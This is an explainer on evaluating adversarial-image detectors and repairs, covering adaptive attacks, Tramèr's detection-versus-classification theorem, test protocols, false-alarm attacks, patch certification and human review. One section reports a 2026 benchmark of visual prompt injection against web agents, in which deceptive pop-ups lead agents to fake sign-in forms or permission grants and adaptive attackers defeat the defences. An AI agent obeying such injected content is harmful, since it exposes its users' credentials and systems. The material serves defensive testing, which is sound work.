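Clean images are enough to set a threshold and measure the false-alarm rate, but the miss rate depends on the attacker. Yun and colleagues tested their detector, which looks for disagreement between a vision model's layers, against two attackers. In both tests, the detector flagged 5% of clean images, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The first attacker saw only the vision model's answers and did not account for the detector, and the system withstood this attack on 97.6% of images. The second attacker knew both the model and the detector, and the system withstood this attack on only 21% to 23% of images.

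Most published miss rates come from ready-made attacks designed only to mislead the vision model. These attacks do nothing to keep the detector's score low, so the filter catches them whenever misleading the model happens to raise that score. The resulting miss rates measure how often attacks get through by chance, and are a poor guide to how the filter would perform against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade it.

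### Ten detectors re-tested

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* re-tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Six did much worse than people had believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against an attacker who did know, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

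Two of the detectors, both trained on attacked images, caught at least 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of them. An attacker who knew about them succeeded every time, and had to change the images only 10% to 13% more than without a detector. On CIFAR-10, the detectors were weak even against an unaware attacker, flagging 40% of clean images in order to catch 70% of attacks.

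Carlini and Wagner also noticed that the most obvious way of adapting an attack often made a detector look far more robust than it was. So if an adaptive test fails to break a detector, an operator can't tell from that result alone whether the detector is good or the test is poor.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

A proof in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a way to judge such results. It shows that, apart from computing time, flagging an attacked image is almost as hard as classifying it correctly. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it seemed easier.

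The theorem treats the vision model and its detector as one system. The system is robust on a clean image at distance e if it labels that image correctly without flagging it, and if it either correctly labels or flags every altered version within distance e. A false alarm on the clean image counts as a failure, so a system can't become robust by flagging everything. Tramèr shows how to turn a system that is robust at distance e into a classifier that never flags anything and is robust at distance e/2 on at least as many images.

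The idea comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the result is not a valid message, so the receiver can detect the error. Choosing the nearest valid message, such as 000 for 010, corrects the error if one digit was flipped but gives the wrong message if two were.

In the proof, a clean image plays the part of a valid message and the perturbation plays the part of the noise. The new classifier works as follows:

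1. It runs the original system on the incoming image. If the image passes, the classifier gives it the system's label.
2. If the system flags the image, the classifier searches all images within distance e/2 for one that passes, and gives that image's label instead.

Let x be a clean image on which the original system is robust, and x′ an attacked version at most e/2 away. If x′ passes, its label is correct, because the system is robust at distance e. If the system flags x′, the search always finds something, since x itself is within range and passes. Call whatever it finds z. Then:

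distance(x, z) ≤ distance(x, x′) + distance(x′, z) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e

The system gives the correct label to every unflagged image within distance e of x, so it labels z correctly. A detector that handles changes of 8 colour steps therefore implies a classifier that handles changes of 4.

The theorem also works in reverse. Anyone with a classifier robust at distance e/2 can build a detector for distance e by flagging every image that has a neighbour within e/2 with a different label. This detector raises false alarms on clean images where the classifier is not robust. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data resisted changes of 4 steps on about 79% of images. The matching detector would resist changes of 8 steps on the same 79%, but it would flag or misclassify the other 21% even when unaltered.

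### Checking a published claim against the theorem

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each, he estimated the robust accuracy that its published error rates implied:

implied robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate − the model's error rate on clean images

One 2021 detector for CIFAR-10 had a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19%, and its model misread 5% of clean images. Together, these rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The theorem implies that someone could turn this detector into a classifier with the same robust accuracy against changes half as large. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% against changes of that size.

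Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table shows three of those 12 detectors and one of the two exceptions.

| Detector | Images | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | at least 67% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | at least 75% | 30% |
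| Roth and colleagues, 2019 (exception) | CIFAR-10 | at least 66% | 79% |

None of the detection papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr concludes that their detection results were probably overstated, mainly because most tests used fixed attacks. Later attacks completely broke many of the detectors.

An operator can do the same calculation with a supplier's figures, but a claim that passes the check may still be wrong. FGSM was the hardest to catch of the ready-made attacks in the layer detector's results table. At 5% false alarms, the detector missed 15.2% of FGSM images, and the model misread 7.5% of clean ones. The calculation gives about 72%, which would raise no suspicion because it is below 79%, even though the adaptive attack left the system with less than a third of that.

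The theorem does not rule out robust detectors in three situations. The classifier in the proof has to search an enormous number of images for every flagged image, which is impractical, so a fast and robust detector could exist without a fast and robust classifier. Tramèr doubts that this helps much, because too little training data seems to limit robustness more than too little computing power does, but nobody has proved it.

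The proof also fails for adversarial patches, because it adds distances, and patch sizes can't be added the same way. If x and x′ differ only within a small patch in the top left corner, and x′ and z differ only within another in the bottom right, then no small patch covers all the differences between x and z. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to certified detection, which relies on covering the patch.

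The theorem is about the worst possible attacker. A detector that fails against someone who knows it may still stop people who copy published attacks, and evidence suggests that most real attackers use crude methods.

### Recent adaptive results

Yun and colleagues measured robust accuracy as the share of images for which the attacker failed to produce a version that the model misread and the filter did not flag. They counted only images that the model read correctly before the attack. The table shows how robust accuracy changed with the threshold for the most and least successful of three versions of the adaptive attack.

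| | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 25% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, most successful version | 20.7% | 26.0% | 44.5% | 68.5% |
| Robust accuracy, least successful version | 23.4% | 32.9% | 54.3% | 74.8% |

Against an informed attacker, lowering the threshold adds little protection relative to the false alarms it causes. Raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 25% protects about 24 more of every 100 attacked images and flags 20 more of every 100 clean ones, a ratio of 1.2. If 1 in 100,000 images is an attack, the rule in the previous section makes this worthwhile only if a miss is more than 80,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. Against the ready-made FGSM attack, going from 1% to 5% false alarms gave a ratio of about 7. An operator who chose a threshold from the ready-made results would greatly overestimate how much protection each extra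 false alarm adds against an informed attacker.

Yun and colleagues also ran an existing adaptive attack on their layer detector and five others. With changes of up to 8 steps and 5% false alarms, their detector had a robust accuracy of 33.7%. BEYOND, which relies on a separate image encoder, had 13.8%, and the other four had 0%. With changes of only about 2.5 steps, BEYOND did better, with 88.4% compared to 75.4% for the layer detector. The largest change a test allows can therefore determine which detector looks better, so an operator should set that limit before comparing products.

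These figures are probably too favourable, since Yun and colleagues leave stronger attacks on their detector to future work. The detector did far better with an adversarially trained classifier. Together they reached a robust accuracy of 93.3% to 93.6% at a false alarm rate of 5%, and raising that rate to 50% would have added only about 3 or 4 percentage points. This supports using both defences, but the combined figure doesn't separate the detector's contribution from the classifier's. It also leaves out every image that the classifier misclassified before the attack.

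Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their verifier, which they trained on adaptive attacks, with four simpler detectors based on the softmax score, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and a classifier of the model's internal activity. They tested each detector against an attack aimed at its own score. The rates below are calculated only over images that misled the model, so they are not comparable with the robust accuracies above.

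| Detection rate | CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, 5% false alarms | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Best of the four others, 5% false alarms | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Verifier, 1% false alarms | 21.5% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| Verifier, different type of attack, 5% false alarms | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

The verifier is clearly better than the others but still misses more than half of the attacks. Nearly all of its advantage comes from training on adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that part of the training on CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.01, and 99.8% of attacks passed.

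The last row shows that training a detector on one kind of adaptive attack does not enable it to catch every kind. The verifier was trained on attacks that limit the change to each colour value. The attack in the last row instead limits the total change to the image, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. On two of the three image sets, the verifier caught less than 5% of these attacks, the share it would have caught by flagging images at random.

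### The false alarms that came with retraining

If a detector misses new attacks, the natural response is to add them to its training data. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures the drawbacks of doing this. It studies software agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as finding the cheapest television. One type sees only a screenshot, and the other also receives a list of the buttons and fields on the page.

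Each attack was a pop-up with ordinary wording, such as a request to sign in again, and a button that led to a harmful destination not shown in the screenshot. An attack succeeded if the agent went on to type into a fake sign-in form, grant a permission or request a file before the defence intervened.

Here too, fixed attacks had made the defences look stronger than they were. On older test pages, where the pop-ups openly stated the malicious task, four of the defences stopped every attack on the agent with the page list. On the new pages, before any adaptation, the attack success rates against the same four were 88.7%, 87.0%, 70.4% and 15.9%. The lowest rate was against SnapGuard, which checks screenshots partly by how complex the image is. The plain borders in that agent's screenshots set off most of SnapGuard's alarms, so the low rate had little to do with recognising attacks. Once an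 attacker who knew the defence could try up to ten versions of each pop-up, the success rate against SnapGuard rose to 80.6%. The average across all the defences was about 92% for both types of agent.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector, WARD-2B, on their attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced the pop-ups on those pages with legitimate notices and removed the harmful destinations. They also used harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench, an older benchmark.

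| | Agent that sees only screenshots | Agent that also gets the page list |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, before retraining | 91.5% | 87.0% |
| Successful attacks, after retraining | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms on legitimate notices, before | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on legitimate notices, after | 38.9% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on VPI-Bench pop-ups, before | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms on VPI-Bench pop-ups, after | 45.6% | 42.1% |

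The retrained detector seems to have learned what a pop-up looks like more than what makes one malicious. A real sign-in request and a fake one can look the same in a screenshot. When they do, no threshold can separate them, so a detector needs other information, such as where the button leads.

The 0% needs some caution because the detector had trained on pages from the same benchmark, and the rates of 91.5% and 87.0% come from the fixed pop-ups, not the adapted ones. Zhang and colleagues describe no new attack adapted to the retrained detector, so an attacker who knew about it might well succeed again. The operator would then have the extra false alarms without the protection.

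The false-alarm rates apply to pages with a pop-up, which are the hardest clean images for this detector. If one page in ten had such a pop-up and the detector raised no false alarms on other pages, the rates over all pages would be about 4% and 8%. Both are still too high for an agent that opens hundreds of pages a day.

### A test protocol

The results so far suggest an order of work for an operator who wants to test a filter before relying on it.

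Testers should set the threshold before running any attacks, using only clean images, and then measure the false-alarm rate on other clean images. Yun and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate with a threshold set on 5,000 clean images and got 5.6% on another 5,000. If testers choose the threshold after seeing the attacks, they can pick the value that separates those attacks best, but it won't work as well against a later attacker.

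Testers should attack the whole system, with full knowledge of the model, the detectors and the threshold. They should have nothing to gain if the filter does well, and they should design an attack for this particular filter, since published attacks target other defences. They also need to check whether their attack is too weak, for example by steadily increasing how much it may change the image. Tramèr points out that a 2021 detector appeared to withstand changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace a 3 with an 8, so the test must have missed attacks that were easy to find.

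An image should count as defended only if the filter catches every successful attack on it. This rule comes from *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022), which attacks each test image in many ways, discards the versions that fail to mislead the model, and records a miss if any remaining version passes the filter. An attacker needs only one version that works, so averaging over attacks makes a filter look safer than it is. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the images from each of five attacks. If it misses the same images every time, 90% of images count as defended. If its misses are independent across attacks, the figure is 59%, and if it misses no image under more than one attack, the figure is 50%.

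The choice of attacks can matter even more than the counting. Granese and colleagues tested feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of attack. To catch 95% of attacked images, the detector had to flag about 25% of clean ones for three of the kinds but 68% for the fourth, which tends to leave the model with no clear top label. A tester who left out the fourth kind would have reported a false-alarm rate less than half of what the detector needed. Under the strict count, the rate was 65%, slightly lower because that count also includes images on which the fourth kind failed but another succeeded.

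The best of the five detectors in the study had to flag 66% of clean CIFAR-10 images to catch 95% of attacked ones, and the worst had to flag 95%. These figures are averages over several sizes and types of change to the images. The attackers did not know about the detectors, so the strict count should include adaptive attacks as well as ready-made ones. A report should list every attack used, because adding an attack can lower the result but never raise it.

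Tests of printed patches should include photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. Five distances, five angles and three kinds of light make 75 combinations for each patch. *AdvScene* reduces the work by building a three-dimensional model of a real place from photographs, adding one fixed patch, and generating new views of it. In seven real scenes, its predictions of whether the patch would mislead the vision model agreed with physical photographs 99.3% of the time. The simpler method of pasting a distorted patch into a picture agreed 93.5% of the time, but for close views from the side, it predicted frequent success for patches that almost never worked.

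In 87 more scenes, patches that worked from the view their designer chose often failed outside a narrow range of positions. AdvScene varies distance and viewpoint but does not focus on lighting, so testers still need photographs from different times of day. It also tests the vision model, not a filter. A detector that examines fine texture might react to small flaws in the generated views, so testers should compare its scores on generated views and real photographs before trusting the results.

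For every view, testers should record whether the patch misled the model and whether the filter flagged it. Suppose a patch appears in 1,000 views and misleads the model in 200. The filter flags 700 views, but only 100 of those 200. Its detection rate over all views is 70%, but it catches only half of the views in which the patch does harm. This can easily happen because a patch may still mislead the model from a distance at which its texture is too small for the filter to detect, even though a patch seen from the front at close range is both easier to detect and more likely to work.

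An evaluation should report missed attacks and false alarms together, at the same threshold. In the web-agent tests, on the agent with the page list, a defence called DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, allowed 74.1% of adaptive attacks, compared with 80.6% for SnapGuard and more than 90% for the rest. But DeAction also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, while the other detectors raised none. Those 60 runs covered only 20 different pages, so even a result of no alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

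The clean images should include some that resemble the attacks. For a street camera, these could be harmless stickers and posters of the same size as the patches, photographed from the same positions. Testers should report the false-alarm rate on these images separately from the rate on ordinary traffic. In the WARD-2B results, a test without harmless pop-ups could have missed almost all the false alarms that retraining added. Testers also need to restart the adaptive attacks after any retraining, because the attacker can adapt to the new version too.

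### Attackers who want false alarms

An attacker may also try to make the filter raise needless alarms, so that the operator stops trusting it or switches it off. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) demonstrated this with detectors for manipulated text. The attack changes a text so that the detector reports an attack but the classifier still gives the correct label. A moderator reviewing the case sees a correct label and a seemingly pointless alarm.

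Rusert tested three detectors with several classifiers on news articles and film reviews. Under attack, the detectors' average accuracy on each collection fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, while the classifiers' accuracy held steady or rose. A simple check on the classifier's confidence restored much of the lost accuracy without retraining. The attacker could see the confidence scores of both the classifier and the detector, so a service that keeps its scores private should be harder to target.

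Someone has manipulated these texts, so the alarms are not false in the sense used for clean images. But they burden the operator just as much, and ordinary miss rates and false-alarm rates don't measure them.

The designs of several image filters suggest a similar weakness. Under the plain agreement rule for certified detection, a patch can raise an alarm by changing the label of just one masked copy, which is much easier than making the model misread the image undetected. Detectors that look for unusual regions can react to striped clothes or detailed artwork, which anyone can wear or hang in front of a camera without altering an image. Testers can measure the problem by trying to trigger as many alarms as possible on images that the model reads correctly, then recording how many one account or one object in the scene can cause.

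The most serious harm could come from the operator raising the threshold in response to deliberately provoked alarms. In the previous section's bell-curve example, a threshold of 3.04 produced 1,200 false alarms a day and caught 4.9 of 10 attacks. One person who uploaded 1,200 alarm-raising images a day would double the workload. If the operator raised the threshold to 3.80 to compensate, the filter would catch only 2.1 attacks a day, and the uploaded images might still score high enough to raise alarms.

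## Deciding what happens to a flagged image

Flagging an image provides no protection unless the system responds to the flag. The system can reject the image, repair it and continue, switch to a safe fallback such as another sensor or a new picture, or send the image to a person. The choice determines how much harm a false alarm does, and therefore how low the operator can set the threshold. It also affects how many attacks succeed, because the response can fail even when the detector correctly flags an attack.

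| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the image | A user loses a legitimate picture, or a camera loses a frame | Attackers learn that the filter caught them and can keep trying until it misses |
| Repair it and carry on | The model works from an altered image, often without anyone knowing | A failed repair does as much harm as a miss, and nobody looks for related attacks |
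| Use a safe fallback | A delay, slower travel or a less convenient check | A miss does less harm if the second sensor or check runs all the time |
| Send it to a person | Review time, and a wait for the user | A reviewer who recognises a campaign can search for earlier misses |

A response that does little harm on a false alarm is still a poor choice if it often fails to stop attacks. Consider a service that receives 10 attacks a day and uses the bell-curve detector from the threshold calculations. If the service rejects flagged images and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, the best threshold catches 4.9 attacks a day and causes 1,200 false alarms. If the service instead repairs flagged images, and this makes each false alarm a tenth as harmful, the best threshold is lower. It catches 7.7 attacks and causes 11,700 false alarms, which together do about as much harm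 as the 1,200 wrongful rejections. But if repair restores the correct output for only 60% of the attacks it is used on, it stops 4.6 attacks a day, fewer than rejection does. Saliuitl recovered about that share on outdoor photographs of people.

### Painting over the patch

Once a detector has located a patch, the simplest repair is to fill the region with black. Inpainting instead fills it with content that matches the surroundings. APEX does this in its third stage with the existing model LaMa, which continues lines and textures from a wide area around the gap. Wang and colleagues decided against generative models because these can add objects that were never in the scene and usually need many steps per image.

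APEX first enlarges the mask slightly so that it covers the edge of the patch. Without this step, the mean squared difference between the repaired image and the original was about 40% larger (calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios), and the object detection model's accuracy score fell by 1 to 2 points. The full process took 6.9 to 9.2 seconds per image on one graphics processor, and inpainting accounted for about 30% of that. Eight processors working on different images at once reduced the average to 1.2 seconds per image, but each image still takes several seconds to process.

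How a patch is filled in can matter almost as much as finding it. *False Positives Matter*, a 2026 conference paper by Jing, Wang and colleagues, compared ways of filling the same located regions. Against one patch, an object detection model scored 92.6% when the regions were inpainted and 79.3% when they were filled with black. Against another patch, the scores were 91.4% and 89.9%.

However, inpainting cannot recover what the patch covered. If a sticker hides a digit on a speed limit sign, the repair may leave a blank white area or fill in a plausible but wrong digit.

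### Recovering the label with two rounds of masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, describe a repair that doesn't need to locate the patch. It uses the same kind of masks as certified detection, at least one of which covers the whole patch, but it returns a label instead of raising an alarm:

1. The model labels one copy of the image for each mask. If all the labels agree, the system returns that label.
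2. If they disagree, the system takes each copy whose label differs from the most common one and adds every mask in turn as a second mask.
3. If a copy keeps its label under every second mask, the system returns that label.
4. If no copy does, the system returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a sticker makes the model read a 50 sign as 100 whenever any of the sticker is visible. Of nine masked copies, eight give 100, and the one that hides the sticker gives 50. The system adds second masks to that copy, gets 50 each time, and returns 50, even though the other eight copies gave 100. If the attacker also makes another copy read 80, one of the second masks will cover the sticker and change that answer to 50, so the system discards the 80.

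The recovered label is certain to be correct if the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks:

f(x with M₁ and M₂) = y for all masks M₁ and M₂

Here x is the clean image and y is its correct label. The two masks may be the same, so the condition includes single masks. The system could return a wrong label in three ways, and the condition rules out each one. The first-round predictions can't all be the same wrong label, because the model predicts y when the mask hides the patch. A wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the model then predicts y. Finally, the system can't return a wrong majority label, because the copy with the patch hidden would have kept the label y under every second mask, so step 3 would have returned y.

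PatchCleanser, using a vision transformer and 36 masks, certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against patches covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the unprotected model. When the masked copies of a clean image disagree, the system usually still finds the right label, so most false alarms only add computing time. A rule that required all copies to agree would flag each of these images.

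Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports with the same masks, and it certified detection on up to 74.3% of images. When they limited its false alarms to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy, it also certified only about 60%. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. Using fewer masks reduced this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

### Training the model to read masked signs

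Road signs are again difficult, because a mask can hide the digits. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German road signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With a small network trained in the ordinary way, a single mask near the edge caused errors on about 3% of signs, but a mask over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in that test.

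The solution is to train the model on signs hidden by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre. The masks and the recovery procedure stay the same, so the proof still holds. All figures in the table are percentages of 2,000 test images.

| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, PatchCleanser | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
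| Small network, ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, masked images | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, masked images | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With ordinary training, PatchCleanser lowered accuracy on both clean and patched signs. Training on masked images raised its certified accuracy from 1.7% to 53.5% in one case and from 4.8% to 60.0% in the other, and reduced its accuracy on clean signs by only 0.6 and 2.4 points.

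An operator who has no defence yet should compare the last row with the undefended model. The defence lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on clean signs from 99.2% to 93.7%, so the number misread rises from 8 to 63 per 1,000. It raises accuracy on patched signs from 76.6% to 85.7%. If all errors were equally harmful, the defence would reduce total harm only if more than 38% of signs carried such a patch. If a stronger attacker could always mislead the undefended model, the certificate would guarantee a gain of at least 60 points on patched signs. Even then, with one attacked sign in 100,000, misreading an attacked sign would have to be about 9,000 times as harmful as misreading a clean one for the defence to reduce total harm.

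An operator could limit the loss by using the masked procedure only on images that another detector flags, and the ordinary model on the rest. The guarantee would apply only to attacks that the other detector catches. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once. Their patches were digital and aimed at the undefended model, so the results for patched signs may not carry over to real stickers.

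### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

As with certified detection, a developer can check PatchCleanser's condition only on labelled test images. Using the model's own answer as the label for an incoming image doesn't solve this. If a patch has changed that answer, the model will normally give a different one when a mask hides the patch, so the image will fail the check.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using up to four masks at once. For an image that appears clean, MRCert issues a certificate if no combination of three masks changes the model's answer. For an image that appears to have a patch, it looks for one mask under which the model's label stays the same whichever three further masks it adds, and returns that label with a certificate.

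In both cases, the certificate guarantees that changing any one patch-sized region of the incoming image would not alter the returned label. Restoring the pixels under the attacker's patch is such a change, so the clean image must get the same label. This reasoning applies only if the image has at most one patch of the stated size. Even then, the label could be wrong, because the system could also misclassify the clean image.

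Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches 16 pixels wide. Of the attacked images that the unprotected model misclassified, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1%, compared with 24.8% when the patches were 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of these images in either test, although it returned the correct label somewhat more often than MRCert.

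The system could act automatically on images with certified labels and send the rest to a fallback, but many clean images also lack a certificate. With 16-pixel patches, 57.8% of clean ImageNet photographs got a correct label with a certificate, so as many as 42% would go to the fallback. With 32-pixel patches, up to 60% could go there. Certification also took about 2.4 seconds per image on one graphics processor (calculated from 34 hours for 50,000 images).

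### Clean images altered without notice

When a filter rejects a clean image, the user notices and can complain, but if it repairs the image instead, the system carries on with an altered version and there may be no sign of the change. Accuracy tests can also miss the damage. Jing and colleagues found that with Jedi, PAD or NutNet running, one common object detection model scored 96.6% to 97.0% on clean photographs, compared with 97.1% without a defence. Yet these methods were erasing faces and shop windows, which didn't lower the score much because the model could detect pedestrians without them.

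Jing and colleagues measured this damage by comparing the regions each method masked with the true positions of the patches. An image counts as damaged if the wrongly masked area is more than a tenth of the correctly masked area. The table gives the range over three patches.

| Method | Damaged images | Share of the masked area that was not a patch | Patches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 2% to 15% | 59% to 80% | 0.3% to 7% |
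| PAD | 88% to 93% | 57% to 62% | 55% to 71% |
| NutNet | 95% to 99.7% | 64% to 90% | 8% to 85% |
| SATED | 1% to 5% | 0.5% to 4% | 65% to 85% |

Jedi damaged few images mainly because it rarely masked anything, and most of what it did mask was harmless. Some of the same researchers developed PAD earlier, which makes their criticism of it more convincing. All these figures come from attacked images, so the rates on clean images could differ.

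PAD tends to mistake people for patches, which can also defeat the purpose of repairing the image. When Wang and colleagues tested printed patches at one metre, attacks on one detection model succeeded in 11.2% of images with PAD and 2.9% with Jedi.

Jing and colleagues propose SATED as a remedy. A vision-language model searches the image for patches using a written description of what they are like. It checks whether each candidate belongs in the scene, as a shop window does in a street and a flower floating over someone's chest probably does not. The model then outputs a written explanation, a segmentation model outlines the patch, and an image editor fills the region. Leaving out the check on whether the content belongs raised the share of damaged images only slightly, to between 1.7% and 5.2% on four patches, so most of the improvement over PAD must come from using a model that can interpret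 the scene.

Even with SATED, the operator should keep the original image and a record of what the filter changed. The written reasons could help someone check a repair later, although a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the region was a patch.

### Repair on small devices

SATED needs large models, which a battery-powered camera can't run. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach of ODDR, the same group's earlier method for finding unusual fragments, to small devices. It simplifies the most unusual fragments instead of removing them, keeping 85% to 90% of their information. It runs on the main processor while the vision model uses the graphics processor.

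For image classification, PatchBlock took about 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop, 0.20 on a Jetson Orin (a small computer used in robots and vehicles) and 0.32 on the cheaper Orin Nano. On larger images for detecting people, the same three devices took 0.33, 0.78 and about 1.4 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels almost 16 metres in the 0.78 seconds the Orin takes. Processing several images together keeps both processors busy, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one image.

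On the laptop, a strong patch reduced one classifier's accuracy from 83.9% to 0%, and PatchBlock restored it to 77.9%. Its effect on clean images is less certain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, but their published "clean accuracy" was measured without PatchBlock, and they don't give the accuracy after filtering. PatchBlock alters the highest-scoring fragments of every image, including clean ones, so an operator should measure accuracy on filtered clean images before installing it.

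### An upload service

Rejection suits an upload service better than most systems, because a user can often send another picture and a short delay does little harm. But false alarms may affect the same people repeatedly. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested a filter for images altered to fool a deepfake detector. The filter flagged fewer than 0.5% of deepfakes without such changes in one test, but on a larger collection it flagged almost every real photograph saved as a low-quality JPEG. Someone whose only copy of a photograph came through a messaging app that compresses pictures could be rejected every time.

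The service could instead repair a copy for the model to analyse and keep the user's original unchanged. For a caption or a search label, a wrong repair then causes a small error that the user can correct. For an insurance claim or an identity document, the altered region could be the evidence, so it would be safer to ask for a new picture before involving a person. A large service usually has too many false alarms to send every flagged image to a person.

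### An entry gate

At a face-recognition gate, a missed attack may let in an intruder, while a false alarm usually delays a legitimate visitor by a few seconds. This justifies a low threshold for flagging images, with a new picture as the first response to a flag. If the filter flags 3% of clean images and errors are independent, about 1 legitimate visitor in 1,100 will be flagged twice in a row. However, a patterned scarf that causes one false alarm is likely to cause another, so the gate also needs another way in, such as a card and code or a guard.

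New pictures also give an attacker more chances. If the detection rate is 96% and attempts are independent, an attacker has an 8% chance of getting at least one unflagged picture in two attempts and an 18% chance in five. The gate should therefore limit attempts and record them. It should not open based on a face repaired by inpainting, because inpainting would add features that the camera did not capture.

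### A moving vehicle

A driverless car can't wait for someone to review a flagged frame, and rejecting the frame leaves it with less information about the road. Xiang and colleagues object to defences that only raise alarms, because an attacker could trigger them constantly and the car has no driver to take over. The car can still slow down or rely on other sensors, but sudden braking is also dangerous. If it braked for each run of false alarms in the earlier video example, it would brake about 160 times an hour.

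The first response should therefore be almost unnoticeable, such as keeping the last confirmed speed limit and giving more weight to lidar or radar. The car can slow down gently if the flag persists or the sensor readings conflict, and stop somewhere safe if it can no longer detect the road reliably. PatchCleanser takes 672 milliseconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 13 metres. A repair that slow could support a decision about a distant sign but not an emergency stop.

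Repairing an image can also remove a real pedestrian whom the filter mistook for a patch. The car should therefore use repair only to add possible hazards. If either the original or repaired image shows a pedestrian, the car should treat the pedestrian as real until another sensor shows that the road is clear. This rule will sometimes make the car slow down for a printed figure, but that is usually much less harmful than failing to slow down for a person.

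## Having people verify flagged images

A person can usually recognise a striped coat that was wrongly flagged as an attack, so human review is an obvious way to remove false alarms. Its main drawback is the time it takes. The example filter flags about 30,000 images a day, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 250 hours, which would require about 42 people reviewing for six hours each. If the filter's false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 3%, the work would take about 8 hours, and at 0.01% it would take less than an hour.

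An operator with a fixed number of reviewers can do this calculation in reverse. Five people with a combined 30 hours of reviewing time a day can check 3,600 flags. With the bell-curve detector from the threshold calculations, a threshold that flags 3,600 of 1,000,000 images catches about 6 of 10 attacks. Catching 7.7 of 10 would take 16 or 17 people. The team also needs spare capacity, because reviewers who can barely keep up on an average day never clear the backlog from a busy day. An attacker who uploads 1,200 images designed to raise alarms adds ten hours of work.

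### How the errors combine

If the system acts only on flags that a reviewer confirms, an attack has to get a flag and then a confirmation before anyone stops it:

combined detection rate = detector's detection rate × share of flagged attacks that reviewers confirm

combined false-alarm rate = detector's false-alarm rate × share of false alarms that reviewers confirm

The table follows one day's images through the example filter, with reviewers who confirm 90% of real attacks and 2% of false alarms.

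| | Attacks | Clean images | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 9.6 | 30,000 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 8.6 | 600 | 1 in 70 |

Human review removes 98% of the false alarms but raises the number of missed attacks from 0.4 to 1.4 a day. Better reviewers could catch at most 1 more attack a day, because reviewers never see the 0.4 that the detector passes. About 69 of every 70 confirmed images are still clean, so a single confirmation would be poor grounds for closing someone's account.

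### What people can see in an attacked image

The assumption that reviewers confirm 90% of attacks is reasonable only for attacks that people can recognise. *IAP* (2025) reports a test in which 28 people with a machine learning background each compared 20 pairs of images, each pair containing a clean image and an attacked version of it. They could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked attacked. They identified the attacked image in 94.5% of the pairs with conspicuous patches, but in only 4.2% of the pairs with patches designed to be hard to see. Random answers would have been right 25% of the time, so most people probably thought that both images were clean.

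These conditions were much easier than real review work. Participants could compare each image with a clean version, and every pair contained an attack. A reviewer normally has no original for comparison, and nearly every image in the queue is clean.

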